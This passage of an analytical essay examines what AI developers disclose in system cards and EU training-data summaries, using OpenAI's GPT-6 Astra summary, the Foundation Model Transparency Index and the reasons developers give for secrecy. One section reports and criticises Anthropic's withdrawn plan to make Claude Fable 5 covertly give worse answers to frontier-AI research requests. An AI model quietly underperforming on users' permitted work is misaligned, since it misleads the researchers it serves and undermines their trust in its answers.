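Developers now publish some of their research on jobs separately from system cards. Anthropic launched its Economic Index in February 2025. It sorts anonymised Claude conversations by the occupational task they resemble, and separates those where people hand over a task from those where they work through it with the model. OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025, a test in which experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's on tasks from 44 occupations. Both are much better evidence about work than GPT-4's bar exam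 score. However, neither measures lost jobs or lower pay, and someone who reads only the system card may not learn that they exist.

### Does the subject belong in a card?

One argument for leaving jobs out of system cards is that nobody has used the model on release day, so a developer can only speculate about its effect on employment. Most effects on jobs also build up over years and across many companies' products, so no developer could work out one model's share of a fall in wages. If developers had to include a section on jobs, they would probably paste in the same paragraphs each time, much as thousands of people on Hugging Face have copied each other's risk sections.

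This argument holds for measured effects, but it doesn't justify saying nothing about jobs. Harm from weapons also depends on who uses a model and how, yet OpenAI and Anthropic test the relevant ability, consider who might use it and publish a judgement before release. They could assess effects on jobs the same way. OpenAI also asked forecasters to estimate how GPT-4's launch would affect competition between developers, which is at least as hard to isolate as an effect on jobs.

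Developers also have usage records that nobody else has. These show which tasks people bring to a model, how quickly those tasks change after a new release, and whether users check the results or simply accept them. An economist with employment statistics may see the effects on jobs only much later. But each developer sees only its own customers, and while its records can show that people now give bookkeeping to a chatbot, they can't show whether a bookkeeper lost hours or took on more clients. To find that out, researchers would need to combine the records with data on pay and hiring.

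Developers could reasonably measure economic effects in regular separate reports and use the card for information specific to the new model, including its results on occupational tasks, the change since its predecessor, the cost of completing a task and a link to the latest usage data. OpenAI already adds dated updates to its cards, so it could add early usage figures a few months after release.

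Commercial incentives would help here, unlike with emissions. A high score on professional tasks is good advertising, so developers have a reason to run the test even if no one asks about jobs. Reporting the same score in the card, as a sign of which occupations are most exposed, would take little extra work.

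## What do developers reveal about architecture and training?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 discloses only that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the usual design for language models, that it was trained on public and licensed data, and that human ratings guided its later training. Citing competition and safety, the report gives "no further details" about the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. Three years earlier, OpenAI had published GPT-3's parameter count, 175 billion, and the share of its training text that came from each source.

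### What would a full account contain?

An outsider who wanted to know how a developer made a model would need six things:

- parameter count: larger models generally need more memory and computing power, so the count helps outsiders estimate running costs and compare models fairly.
- architecture: how the model arranges and uses its parameters. Researchers need this to study its inner workings, or to judge whether a better score comes from a better design or just from more computing.
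- training compute: the total amount of calculation. Together with the type of hardware, it allows estimates of cost, energy use and emissions.
- data sources and proportions: what the model learned from, and how much of each kind. Researchers also want to know whether the training data included the questions in public tests, which would inflate the model's scores.
- human labour: who wrote, labelled and rated the data, with what instructions and for what pay. The instructions show whose judgement the model learned to imitate.
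- post-training method: which behaviour the developer rewarded, and how. Without this, it is hard to tell whether a good safety result reflects generally good behaviour or practice on similar tests.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains why information about training data matters to outsiders. Copyright holders and people whose personal data a developer collected need it to enforce their rights. Businesses can use it to check whether the data is diverse enough for their customers, and researchers can use it to study a model's limitations. Companies may also want to know whether a rival trained a model on their models' outputs.

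Readers can estimate some of these figures from others. For a conventional language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) processed in training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) records that the Israeli developer AI21 Labs once disclosed a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens and training compute of 6 × 10²³ operations. If the model was trained on a single pass through the corpus, it would have had about 83 billion parameters.

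### Two accounts of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has published two accounts of how it trained GPT-6 Astra, one in the system card and one in the public summary that EU law requires.

Only two paragraphs in the card's section on data and training are about training. In the first, which is one sentence long, OpenAI says it used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. The second describes in general terms how reinforcement learning teaches its models to reason. Both paragraphs could also describe Astra's recent predecessors. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment partly to the composition of the pre-training data, but the safety overview doesn't explain what changed. OpenAI also says it trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, to make the model resist prompt injection.

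OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a seven-page form dated September 2, the day before the model's release. It is a clear improvement on the company's earlier practice. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, days after the EU duty took effect, and Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* pointed out that the model's card described the training data only very briefly.

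The first part of the form covers the model and the size of its training data. OpenAI states that Astra is not a modification of an earlier model, which suggests that the company trained it from scratch. OpenAI also gives a size range for each type of data.

| Type of data | Size | Content, as OpenAI describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | Web pages, reference works, technical documentation, source code and other text |
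| Images | More than 1 billion | Natural scenes, objects, people and diagrams |
| Audio | More than 1 million hours | Conversation, narration, instruction and information |
| Video | More than 1 million hours | Spoken, narrated, instructional and general-interest material |

A million hours is about 114 years of continuous playback, though OpenAI used some of the audio and video as transcripts or captions. The Commission offers only three bands for each type of data, and the top one has no upper limit, so a developer would tick the same box for 11 trillion tokens as for 100 trillion.

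OpenAI's other general answers are less specific. It writes that the data includes "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026", four weeks before release. Read literally, this gives no date for the rest of the data. It reports "strong English coverage" and substantial representation of the EU's official languages, without percentages. It also applies the summary to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle" without naming them, although the Commission wants a shared summary to specify every model it covers.

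### Where did Astra's data come from?

The second part of the form divides the data by source.

**Public datasets.** OpenAI names one public dataset, text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The Commission asks for the name of every "large" public dataset and a link to it, where "large" means more than 3% of the public datasets of its type. If a developer used only part of a dataset, it should also explain how it chose that part. OpenAI gives no link and doesn't say which editions it used. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had criticised the same omission in other summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) explains that each edition dates from a different time, so outsiders need to know the edition to find out which pages a developer used.

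OpenAI also reports using public datasets of images, audio and video, but it names none that make up more than 3% of a collection. If there are none, each of the three collections must combine at least 34 datasets, because 33 datasets of no more than 3% each add up to at most 99%. This is possible, but the mixture would be remarkably even.

**Private datasets.** The Commission asks developers to tick yes or no to whether they have bought licences from rightsholders. OpenAI added and ticked a third box, "Other", explaining that it enters into "broad partnerships" that may include access to private archives. It also obtained private data from other third parties, which it describes only as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". The Commission doesn't require developers to name the licensed collections, or other private ones that aren't publicly known. But for the latter it asks for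 the languages covered and a description of the content, such as whether it includes personal data or copyrighted works, and OpenAI provides neither.

**Crawled data.** OpenAI automatically collects web pages with its own crawler, GPTBot. OpenAI says it designed GPTBot to obey robots.txt, a file in which website owners can tell crawlers to stay away, and did not design it to get around paywalls. OpenAI also used a US government list of notorious piracy markets to help filter out sites that persistently infringe copyright.

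OpenAI gives the collection period as "approximately March 2013 – May 2026". The period starts before OpenAI was founded in December 2015, although this part of the form is for material that the developer crawled or had others crawl for it. The start date may refer to older material that OpenAI acquired later, or to the age of the pages, but OpenAI doesn't explain.

**User data.** OpenAI answers "no" when asked whether it used people's interactions with the model, and "yes" when asked about its other products. The first answer alone would be misleading, because OpenAI may train its models, including Astra, on what individuals do in products such as ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, depending on their settings and opt-outs.

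**Synthetic data.** OpenAI's most concrete answer is that it used GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 to generate training data for Astra. It also used specialised models, some from other companies, for subjects and languages where data is scarce. It doesn't name those models. The Commission asks for links to the summaries of the general-purpose models, where available, so that readers can trace the synthetic data to the data those models were trained on. OpenAI gives no links, and the lab in Dublin could find no summary for two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra.

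OpenAI and its vendors also create data. OpenAI says, for example, that experienced professionals produced material resembling real office work. It doesn't disclose how many people did this, where they live or what they earned, and the Commission doesn't ask for these details.

In the last part of the form, OpenAI describes how it respects opt-outs and removes illegal content. It writes that its measures against illegal content "may include" automated filters, keyword rules and classifiers, so readers can't tell which of these it applied to Astra's data.

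Even perfect answers would have left large gaps, because the Commission designed the form to inform people with rights in the data. The form has no fields for parameter count, architecture or training compute, and the Commission expressly does not require the exact mix of sources. OpenAI doesn't volunteer any of these in the summary or in the card's section on training. Outsiders therefore can't apply the rule of thumb for estimating one figure from two others to Astra, because they have only a minimum for one of the three.

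### Do categories count as domain names?

In the part on crawled data, the Commission asks for a "summary of the most relevant domain names crawled". OpenAI lists types of site instead of naming any domains: academic, research and patent repositories, legal and government resources, document-sharing services, community sites and regional portals.

In this field, the Commission instructs developers to list domains in the form "example.com", covering the top 10% by the amount of content they took from each. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Developers may supply the list as a downloadable file.

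OpenAI can argue that the Commission lets developers describe the domains instead of listing them. In the notice that accompanies the form, the Commission twice describes this requirement as a summary in "summarised narrative form" and says it is trying to protect trade secrets.

This reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. In a footnote to the phrase "summarised narrative form", the Commission describes the field as requiring a list of domain names. The concession to smaller companies would be pointless if one sentence of categories were enough. The form also has a separate field for the types of website crawled, which OpenAI had already filled in with similar categories. The law firm Pinsent Masons likewise says that developers must provide a list.

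OpenAI's answer therefore does not appear to satisfy the template, although the final decision lies with the EU's AI Office and the courts. The instructions are ambiguous on a different point. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that nobody was sure whether the 10% applied to each type of content or to all of it together, or how to measure size. Those questions affect which names belong on the list, and a developer could settle them by stating the method it chose.

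Other developers hadn't named the websites they crawled either. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries in early August, before Astra's appeared, and none of them included this information. A newspaper that wants to know whether OpenAI trained Astra on its articles can learn from the summary how to block GPTBot in future, but not whether GPTBot has already visited its site. The Commission recommends that developers answer such questions on request, but this is voluntary, and OpenAI doesn't say in the summary whether it does.

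### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Judging whether OpenAI is unusual requires more than one model's documents. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, compares companies on the same questions. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 34 of which concern how the model is made.

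A company scores one point on an indicator if it has published enough information to meet a written standard, and zero otherwise. To earn the point for licensed data, for example, it must disclose the five largest sources. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average. A company can also earn a point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the party that has it, such as a cloud provider that knows how much energy the training used. The score measures openness, so a company could in principle earn full marks while using data it had no right to use.

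The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in any edition, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, presents the December 2025 edition as the current one. Its scores are for models that were flagships in May 2025, so they are not direct evidence about Astra or other 2026 models.

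Companies were most secretive about what went into their models. On average, they earned 31% of the points for disclosing how they acquired data, 26% for compute, and 15% for the properties of the data, such as its size and mix of languages. Only IBM disclosed its sources of licensed data. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells language models to businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the tests they used to advertise their models.

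### Did developers become more secretive?

Much of the fall from 58 to 40.69 comes from changes in the Index rather than from companies becoming less open. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, only 9 were unchanged and 55 were new. Wan and colleagues derived the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. They also made some standards stricter. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point with almost any description of several of its model's capabilities. In 2025, it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for after pre-training.

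The group of companies also changed, and the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged only 21.5. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by 5 or 6 points, about a third of the drop in the overall average. Seven of the nine scored lower, while IBM's and Writer's scores rose sharply.

Reporting methods also affect scores. In 2024, every company wrote its own report. In 2025, only seven did, and Wan and colleagues compiled the other six from public sources. The companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average. Some of the gap may be because secretive companies decline to take part, but companies that write their own reports can also disclose new information that no researcher could have found.

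The best evidence of a real decline comes from individual answers on topics that both editions covered. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta had reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips for an earlier model but did not say how many chips it used for Llama 4, although it gave the chip type and the total hours of computing. These cases are too few to measure a trend across the industry, but changes in the scoring can't explain them.

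### How do the main developers compare?

The table shows seven companies' total scores in the 2025 Index and the share of points each earned in four areas. "Model information" covers a model's size and architecture, any models it derives from, and the time and computing needed to run it.

| Company | Total | Acquiring data | Properties of data | Compute | Model information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
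| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Google | 41 | 33% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 17% | 20% | 44% | 75% |
| Meta | 31 | 33% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |

In one passage, Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the figures in the table produce their reported average.

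Anthropic's total is higher than OpenAI's and Google's mainly because it publishes more about its policies, safeguards and users. It earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing how it built its model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has a lower total but revealed much more about compute, including its hardware and how long the final training run took. Among the large American technology companies, only Meta and IBM disclosed anything about environmental impact. Meta estimated that training Llama 4 caused emissions equivalent to 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide, before counting its purchases of clean energy.

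IBM even published the cost of its Granite 3 8B model, which it put at about $10 million, with $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for finding good training settings, the final pre-training run, and post-training. This shows that a company can disclose its training costs and stay in business. It is weaker evidence about the largest models, because a model with 8 billion parameters is small and IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may demand such information before they buy.

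For models released in 2026, the EU's public summaries of training content allow a more recent comparison. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a method for grading these summaries with 242 checks. An evaluator marks each check as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, important checks count for more, and a second evaluator verifies the result. Each summary gets one grade for transparency, meaning whether the information is clear and complete, and another for usefulness to people who want to act on it. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

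The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that applies this method, now lists 80 summaries. Astra's summary gets C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which share a summary, get C and D+, as does Meta's Muse Spark. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gets C+ and C, and DeepSeek-V4 gets D+ for both. These grades are too close to help much in choosing between the companies. Much smaller organisations do better. Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss public initiative, gets A and A+.

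Blankvoort and colleagues count optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who go beyond the minimum, so the grades are not legal verdicts. A developer can also get a high grade without revealing much. The image company Bria AI got B+ and A for a model it had trained only on licensed data, about which the Commission asks very little.

The lab also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which it hasn't found one. Fourteen are Google's, although Google sometimes covers a whole family of models in one document, which may explain some of these gaps. Four are IBM's Granite models and two are Writer's, even though these are the two most open companies in the 2025 Index.

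### Why don't open weights reveal the training data?

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let people download the parameters, or weights, of the models that Wan and colleagues scored. Each company earned 75% of the points for model information but only 20% for the properties of the data. Their total scores average about 30, while Writer scored 72 without releasing its weights.

Developers who publish a model's weights also disclose its architecture, since people need to know it to run the model. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, study how the model works inside, and train it further.

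The training data is different, because the file contains only the numbers that training produced. Successive passages adjust the same parameters, and the file doesn't record which passage caused which change. The file is also too small to hold the text. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, while ten trillion tokens of English text take up roughly 40,000 gigabytes, about 200 times as much.

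Models memorise some passages, especially ones that appear many times in the training data. Outsiders can sometimes get a model to repeat such a passage, or test whether it predicts a particular text unusually well. The results can be useful evidence for an author who already suspects that a developer used a certain book. But the model may have learned the passage from a quotation or a pirated copy on another site, and a failure to reproduce it doesn't prove that the book was absent from the training data.

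These tests also work one text at a time. They can't produce a list of sources or their exact proportions, and they can't show whether the developer paid for a licence or how much it paid the people who labelled the data. Outsiders depend on the developer's own records for those facts, even if they can download the model.

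## Why do developers withhold training details?

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI named competition and safety as its reasons for withholding training details, but didn't indicate which mattered more. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and then chief scientist, said competition did. Vincent's interview for The Verge, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, quotes him as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, similarly reports him saying that OpenAI mainly wanted to stop commercial rivals from quickly replicating its work. In *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), a talk Stanford eCorner published that April, Sutskever said that models were still in "the competitive phase" and not yet capable enough for safety to drive the decision.

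Sutskever is believable when he plays down safety as a reason for withholding training details, because safety is the more flattering reason. He also expected it to become the main reason as models grew more powerful, so his answers are good evidence about GPT-4 but much weaker evidence about the models of 2026.

### What would a rival gain?

According to Sutskever, almost everyone at OpenAI had worked on GPT-4 for a very long time, and many other companies wanted to build the same thing. Publishing its methods would have given rivals the results of experiments OpenAI had paid for.

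Patents are meant to discourage secrecy by giving inventors a temporary monopoly in return for publishing. Written Description (2025), a blog on innovation law, explains why AI companies often prefer secrecy anyway. A patent application can become public after 18 months, the invention may turn out to be ineligible, and the owner would struggle to detect a rival using the method on the rival's own servers. A trade secret is easy to keep in this field and can last longer than a patent. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic calls its training data a "proprietary mix", which suggests that it views its data similarly.

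Some training details would help a rival more than others. A parameter count is of little use by itself, and competitors can roughly guess it from a model's price and speed. It is more useful alongside the amount of training data. With a budget of 6 × 10²⁵ operations, a developer could train a model with 1 trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, or one with 200 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. A rival that knew which choice had worked could skip some expensive trial runs.

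Developers find good data proportions and training methods largely by experiment, which makes these details valuable. The search for good training settings accounted for about a fifth of the cost of IBM's Granite 3 8B. A competitor with the same settings could avoid much of that expense, though it would still have to prepare the data and pay for the final run.

Even the GPT-4 report gave OpenAI's rivals some useful information. It showed that OpenAI had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its prediction errors, from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. The chart set GPT-4's training compute to 1, so readers could see the shape of the curve but not how much compute any point represented. Evidence that the returns were so predictable would have helped a company decide whether to pay for a much larger model.

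Secrecy about training methods may protect the leading companies more from companies with fewer chips than from each other. Mertens and Thompson (2026) found that training compute explains 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier, which suggests that secret methods matter less there than developers imply. But if the leading companies all know much the same methods, those methods would explain little of the difference between them but could still be very useful to an outsider. Mertens and Thompson also found that, away from the frontier, proprietary techniques and shared progress in algorithms greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

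### How long does the advantage last?

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. The essay *How useful is the information you get* concludes that AI companies don't have much "secret sauce", since open models stay close despite having less computing power and worse data.

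These lags measure how quickly others match a result by any means, including copying the model's outputs, so they don't show how long a particular secret lasts. Still, once rivals have an equally good model, the training recipe for the original is worth much less to them.

A four-month lead can earn a developer a lot of money, so competition is a good reason to withhold a valuable method on release day, but a much weaker reason to withhold it forever. Developers could publish more about each model a year or two after its release, although they might need to wait longer to disclose methods they still use in newer models.

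### Would the details help someone build a dangerous model?

At Stanford, Sutskever asked his audience to imagine an AI that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, handling the paperwork and rent and hiring the technicians. He thought open-sourcing such a model would be irresponsible. He accepted that a serious argument for openness is that it prevents power from concentrating in the few companies that build AI, but he thought the danger would outweigh this benefit once models became capable enough.

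The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold the weights of a very dangerous model, but a much weaker reason to withhold facts about its training. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model's abilities immediately and can train away its refusals, whereas someone who learns only that the model has a trillion parameters still needs the chips, data and engineers to build one. Kahn notes that OpenAI also kept GPT-4's carbon footprint secret, though that figure seems unlikely to help anyone make a weapon.

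Some training details could help a less careful company develop dangerous abilities sooner. Examples are how a developer trained a model to find and exploit software flaws for hours without supervision, and which specialised biology datasets gave a model its laboratory skills. Total compute, the share of the training text in Swahili and the pay of data workers would hardly help such a company.

The safety argument for withholding training details has become stronger since 2023 because models now have dangerous abilities. GPT-4 was poor at writing attacks on software, while OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. But secrecy seems to delay the spread of these abilities only for a limited time. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the best open models were four to seven months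 behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. The article adds that users can remove the open models' guardrails. A delay of a few months is still useful if defenders use it to fix the flaws that a closed model has found.

Secrecy can also make models less safe. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic told Vincent that people need to know what a model learned from to predict where it will fail. He compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have been trained in snow. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had a right to keep its business secrets but asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest fixes. Sutskever agreed that letting more people study the models would teach people more about them, and OpenAI had given some academic institutions access for this reason. They could study how GPT-4 behaved, but access to a model doesn't by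 itself reveal its training data.

In a more recent example, OpenAI says that a change to Astra's pre-training data improved the model's alignment. If so, a full description of the change would help other developers make their own models safer, so the competitive reason for withholding it conflicts with safety.

### Anthropic's limits on frontier development

In June 2026, Anthropic restricted what Claude Fable 5 would do for people building frontier language models. The restriction covered requests about pre-training systems, infrastructure for training on many machines at once, and AI chip design. Anthropic gave a safety reason for the restriction, which also protected its business.

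Claude Fable 5 openly passed dangerous questions about biology and hacking to a weaker model, but for questions about frontier AI development, Anthropic planned to make the answers worse without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the card's original text, which lists methods such as modifying the prompt and steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic expected these measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

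The policy appeared in a paragraph of a 319-page system card, and researchers began protesting within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports their objections. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the claim that companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. In his view, the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated.

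Anthropic apologised the day after the release for making "the wrong tradeoff" and revised the card on June 11. Anthropic explains in the revised card that its apps now pass these requests to a Claude Opus model and tell the user. Its standard programming interface blocks them and gives a reason. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

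Hidden limits have one technical advantage, since a user who can see a block can keep rewording the request until it gets through. But they also give every researcher a reason to distrust a disappointing answer, including the vast majority whose requests never triggered them. Anthropic also lists undermining research at other AI developers in the card as one way a misaligned model could cause harm, and the original policy would have deliberately done a mild version of this.

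The revision removed the concealment but left Anthropic's motive unclear. Anthropic says it worries that Claude could speed up AI development in general, and in particular help other developers build equally risky models without equally good safeguards. In the same paragraph, it notes that using Claude to build competing models already breaks its terms of service. A later heading in the card refers to the original limits as "competitive use safeguards". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* interprets the policy as a response to fears that rivals, especially in China, would use Claude to build competing models.

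If rivals' weak safeguards were the only concern, Anthropic could exempt developers with good safeguards, much as it gives vetted biologists and security researchers access to Mythos, but it mentions no such exemption in its description of the limits. The company does say that the limits shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI research and development, so it isn't trying to block everyone who might build a competing product. That is only weak evidence of a safety motive, because most small developers don't threaten Anthropic's business. Safety and commercial motives probably both played a part. It is also hard to infer a developer's motive when it leaves a training method out of a system card, since a cautious company and a purely commercial one would both do so.

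### Reasons that developers seldom give in cards

Critics have long suspected that developers hide their data sources to avoid copyright lawsuits. Artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing makers of image generators when OpenAI released GPT-4. Vincent asked Sutskever whether legal liability was one reason for the secrecy. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He didn't answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

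Fear of lawsuits is only an inferred motive, but it would help explain why OpenAI didn't name the sites it crawled for Astra. A list of the largest sites would tell competitors fairly little, because they can crawl the same public web, but a publisher could use it to support a legal claim. A cautious lawyer might also advise a company that had done nothing wrong to withhold the list, so withholding it isn't evidence of piracy. Developers can reasonably want to avoid the cost of unfounded lawsuits, but wanting to avoid well-founded ones doesn't justify secrecy.

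**Privacy.** Developers may withhold details because training data can include personal information, such as that in web pages or in the ChatGPT conversations OpenAI may have used to train Astra. This motive is also an inference, since in the Astra card OpenAI cites privacy as a reason for filtering its data, not for withholding details about it. Privacy is a very good reason not to release the data itself, but a developer can report the share of medical text in its data, or name the newspapers it crawled, without exposing anyone's personal information.

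**Distillation.** Developers say openly that they want to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs, a form of distillation. Anthropic built Fable 5 with classifiers that look for such attempts, and Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that someone sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to learn what makes it work so well. Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* reports that Tishler, a trade-secret lawyer, said it wasn't clear whether the practice was illegal. Developers also distil their own models to make smaller ones, and Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* notes that Anthropic calls the technique "widely used and legitimate".

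Developers have a reason to hide a model's raw chain of thought, which rivals could use for distillation (training another model on its outputs). Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, argues in Interconnects that these reasoning traces are especially effective for this. But distillation doesn't require knowing a model's parameter count or data sources, so this motive can't explain most of what the cards leave out. Distillation also weakens the competitive case for secrecy, because a rival that can copy a model's behaviour has less need to know how it was trained.

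A developer might also be vague about its synthetic data because it trained on a rival's outputs without permission. Other companies' models helped generate Astra's data. OpenAI may well have had permission to use them, but it doesn't name them, so readers can't check.

Developers may withhold training methods for national security reasons. If Mertens and Thompson are right that better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, an adversary with few advanced chips would gain much from them. Methods are also hard to protect. RAND, an American policy research organisation, points out that a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents and employees' memories and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

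This is a serious argument for keeping important methods out of a public document. It comes mostly from outside analysts, and the claim that it motivated Anthropic's June limits is an inference. The argument doesn't justify withholding details about the licences a developer bought or the wages it paid.

Documentation takes work, and a company may see no point in it if no customer or regulator asks for it. This explanation, too, is mostly an inference, although it fits what employees told Reuel and colleagues about why companies skip evaluations. Some details take far more work to document than others. A developer already knows its model's parameter count and has records of the computing it used, and it can count the pages from each website with a simple program. Finding out who owns the rights to billions of pages would be a huge task, so the effort required is a reasonable excuse for an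 incomplete list of rightsholders but a poor one for leaving out the parameter count.

### Companies that disclose more

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that IBM is the only company in the Transparency Index that gives outsiders enough detail to replicate its training data and gives external parties such as auditors access to it. It concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on incentives across the industry. That may be too strong, since IBM's business customers have reasons to care where the data came from that users of a free chatbot may not share. IBM also isn't competing to build the most capable model, so it has less to lose from disclosure.

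Open-weight developers are closer to the frontier, and they still attract customers despite revealing their models' size and architecture to every competitor. A company that is behind may gain more from releasing weights than the leader would, because free weights help it win users. Even so, the success of open-weight developers makes it hard to argue that publishing a parameter count would ruin a developer. They don't disclose their data proportions, perhaps because they consider the data more valuable than the architecture or because they worry about copyright.

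Developers can also give approximate figures. OpenAI's figure for Astra's training text, more than 10 trillion tokens, is too vague to help competitors or anyone else. A narrower range would be more useful. For example, if OpenAI said that training took between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, researchers could roughly estimate the energy used, but rivals still wouldn't know how the company had divided the computing between a larger model and more data.

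Developers can share details that are too sensitive to publish with people who promise to keep them confidential. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to share more technical information with third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. OpenAI would still make the decision. Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy but told Vincent that individual companies shouldn't be making these choices. She wanted agreed rules and a larger role for independent third parties.

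Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, but they want independent auditors to see them, including training processes and how a company allocates its computing power. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could summarize material too sensitive to share even with them. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems.

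Giving auditors confidential access to training details largely answers the objections based on competition, safety and national security, provided that the auditors keep those details secret. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her book would still need an auditor to share the answer with her. The auditor could search the data for the title and tell her only whether it appears.

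### Which details does each reason cover?

| Reason | Who gives it | Details it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | OpenAI, openly | Training methods, data proportions and new architectures, for a limited time |
| Safety | OpenAI and Anthropic, openly | Methods and datasets that create dangerous abilities; ways around safeguards |
| Copyright | Critics; Sutskever gave a different reason | Names of websites, books and datasets, though only unfounded claims justify secrecy |
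| Privacy | Inferred | The data itself, especially users' conversations |
| Distillation | Developers, as a reason to restrict use | Raw chains of thought |
| National security | Mostly outside analysts | Training methods |
| Cost | Inferred | A complete record of who owns the data |

None of these reasons justifies withholding a rough figure for training compute, the energy used, or the number of data workers and their pay. The case for withholding an exact parameter count is stronger, because a rival could find it somewhat useful for a few months. Developers could easily list the largest websites they crawled without exposing anyone's private data, so the main obstacle to publishing that list is probably the risk of being sued.

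## How reliable is the evidence in a system card?

Developers keep most training details private, so readers have to judge a model largely by the test results in its card. The developer usually chooses those tests, runs them and interprets the scores. Even an honest developer can mislead readers, because reasonable choices about how to run a test can change a score by dozens of points.

### How much do the developer's choices matter?

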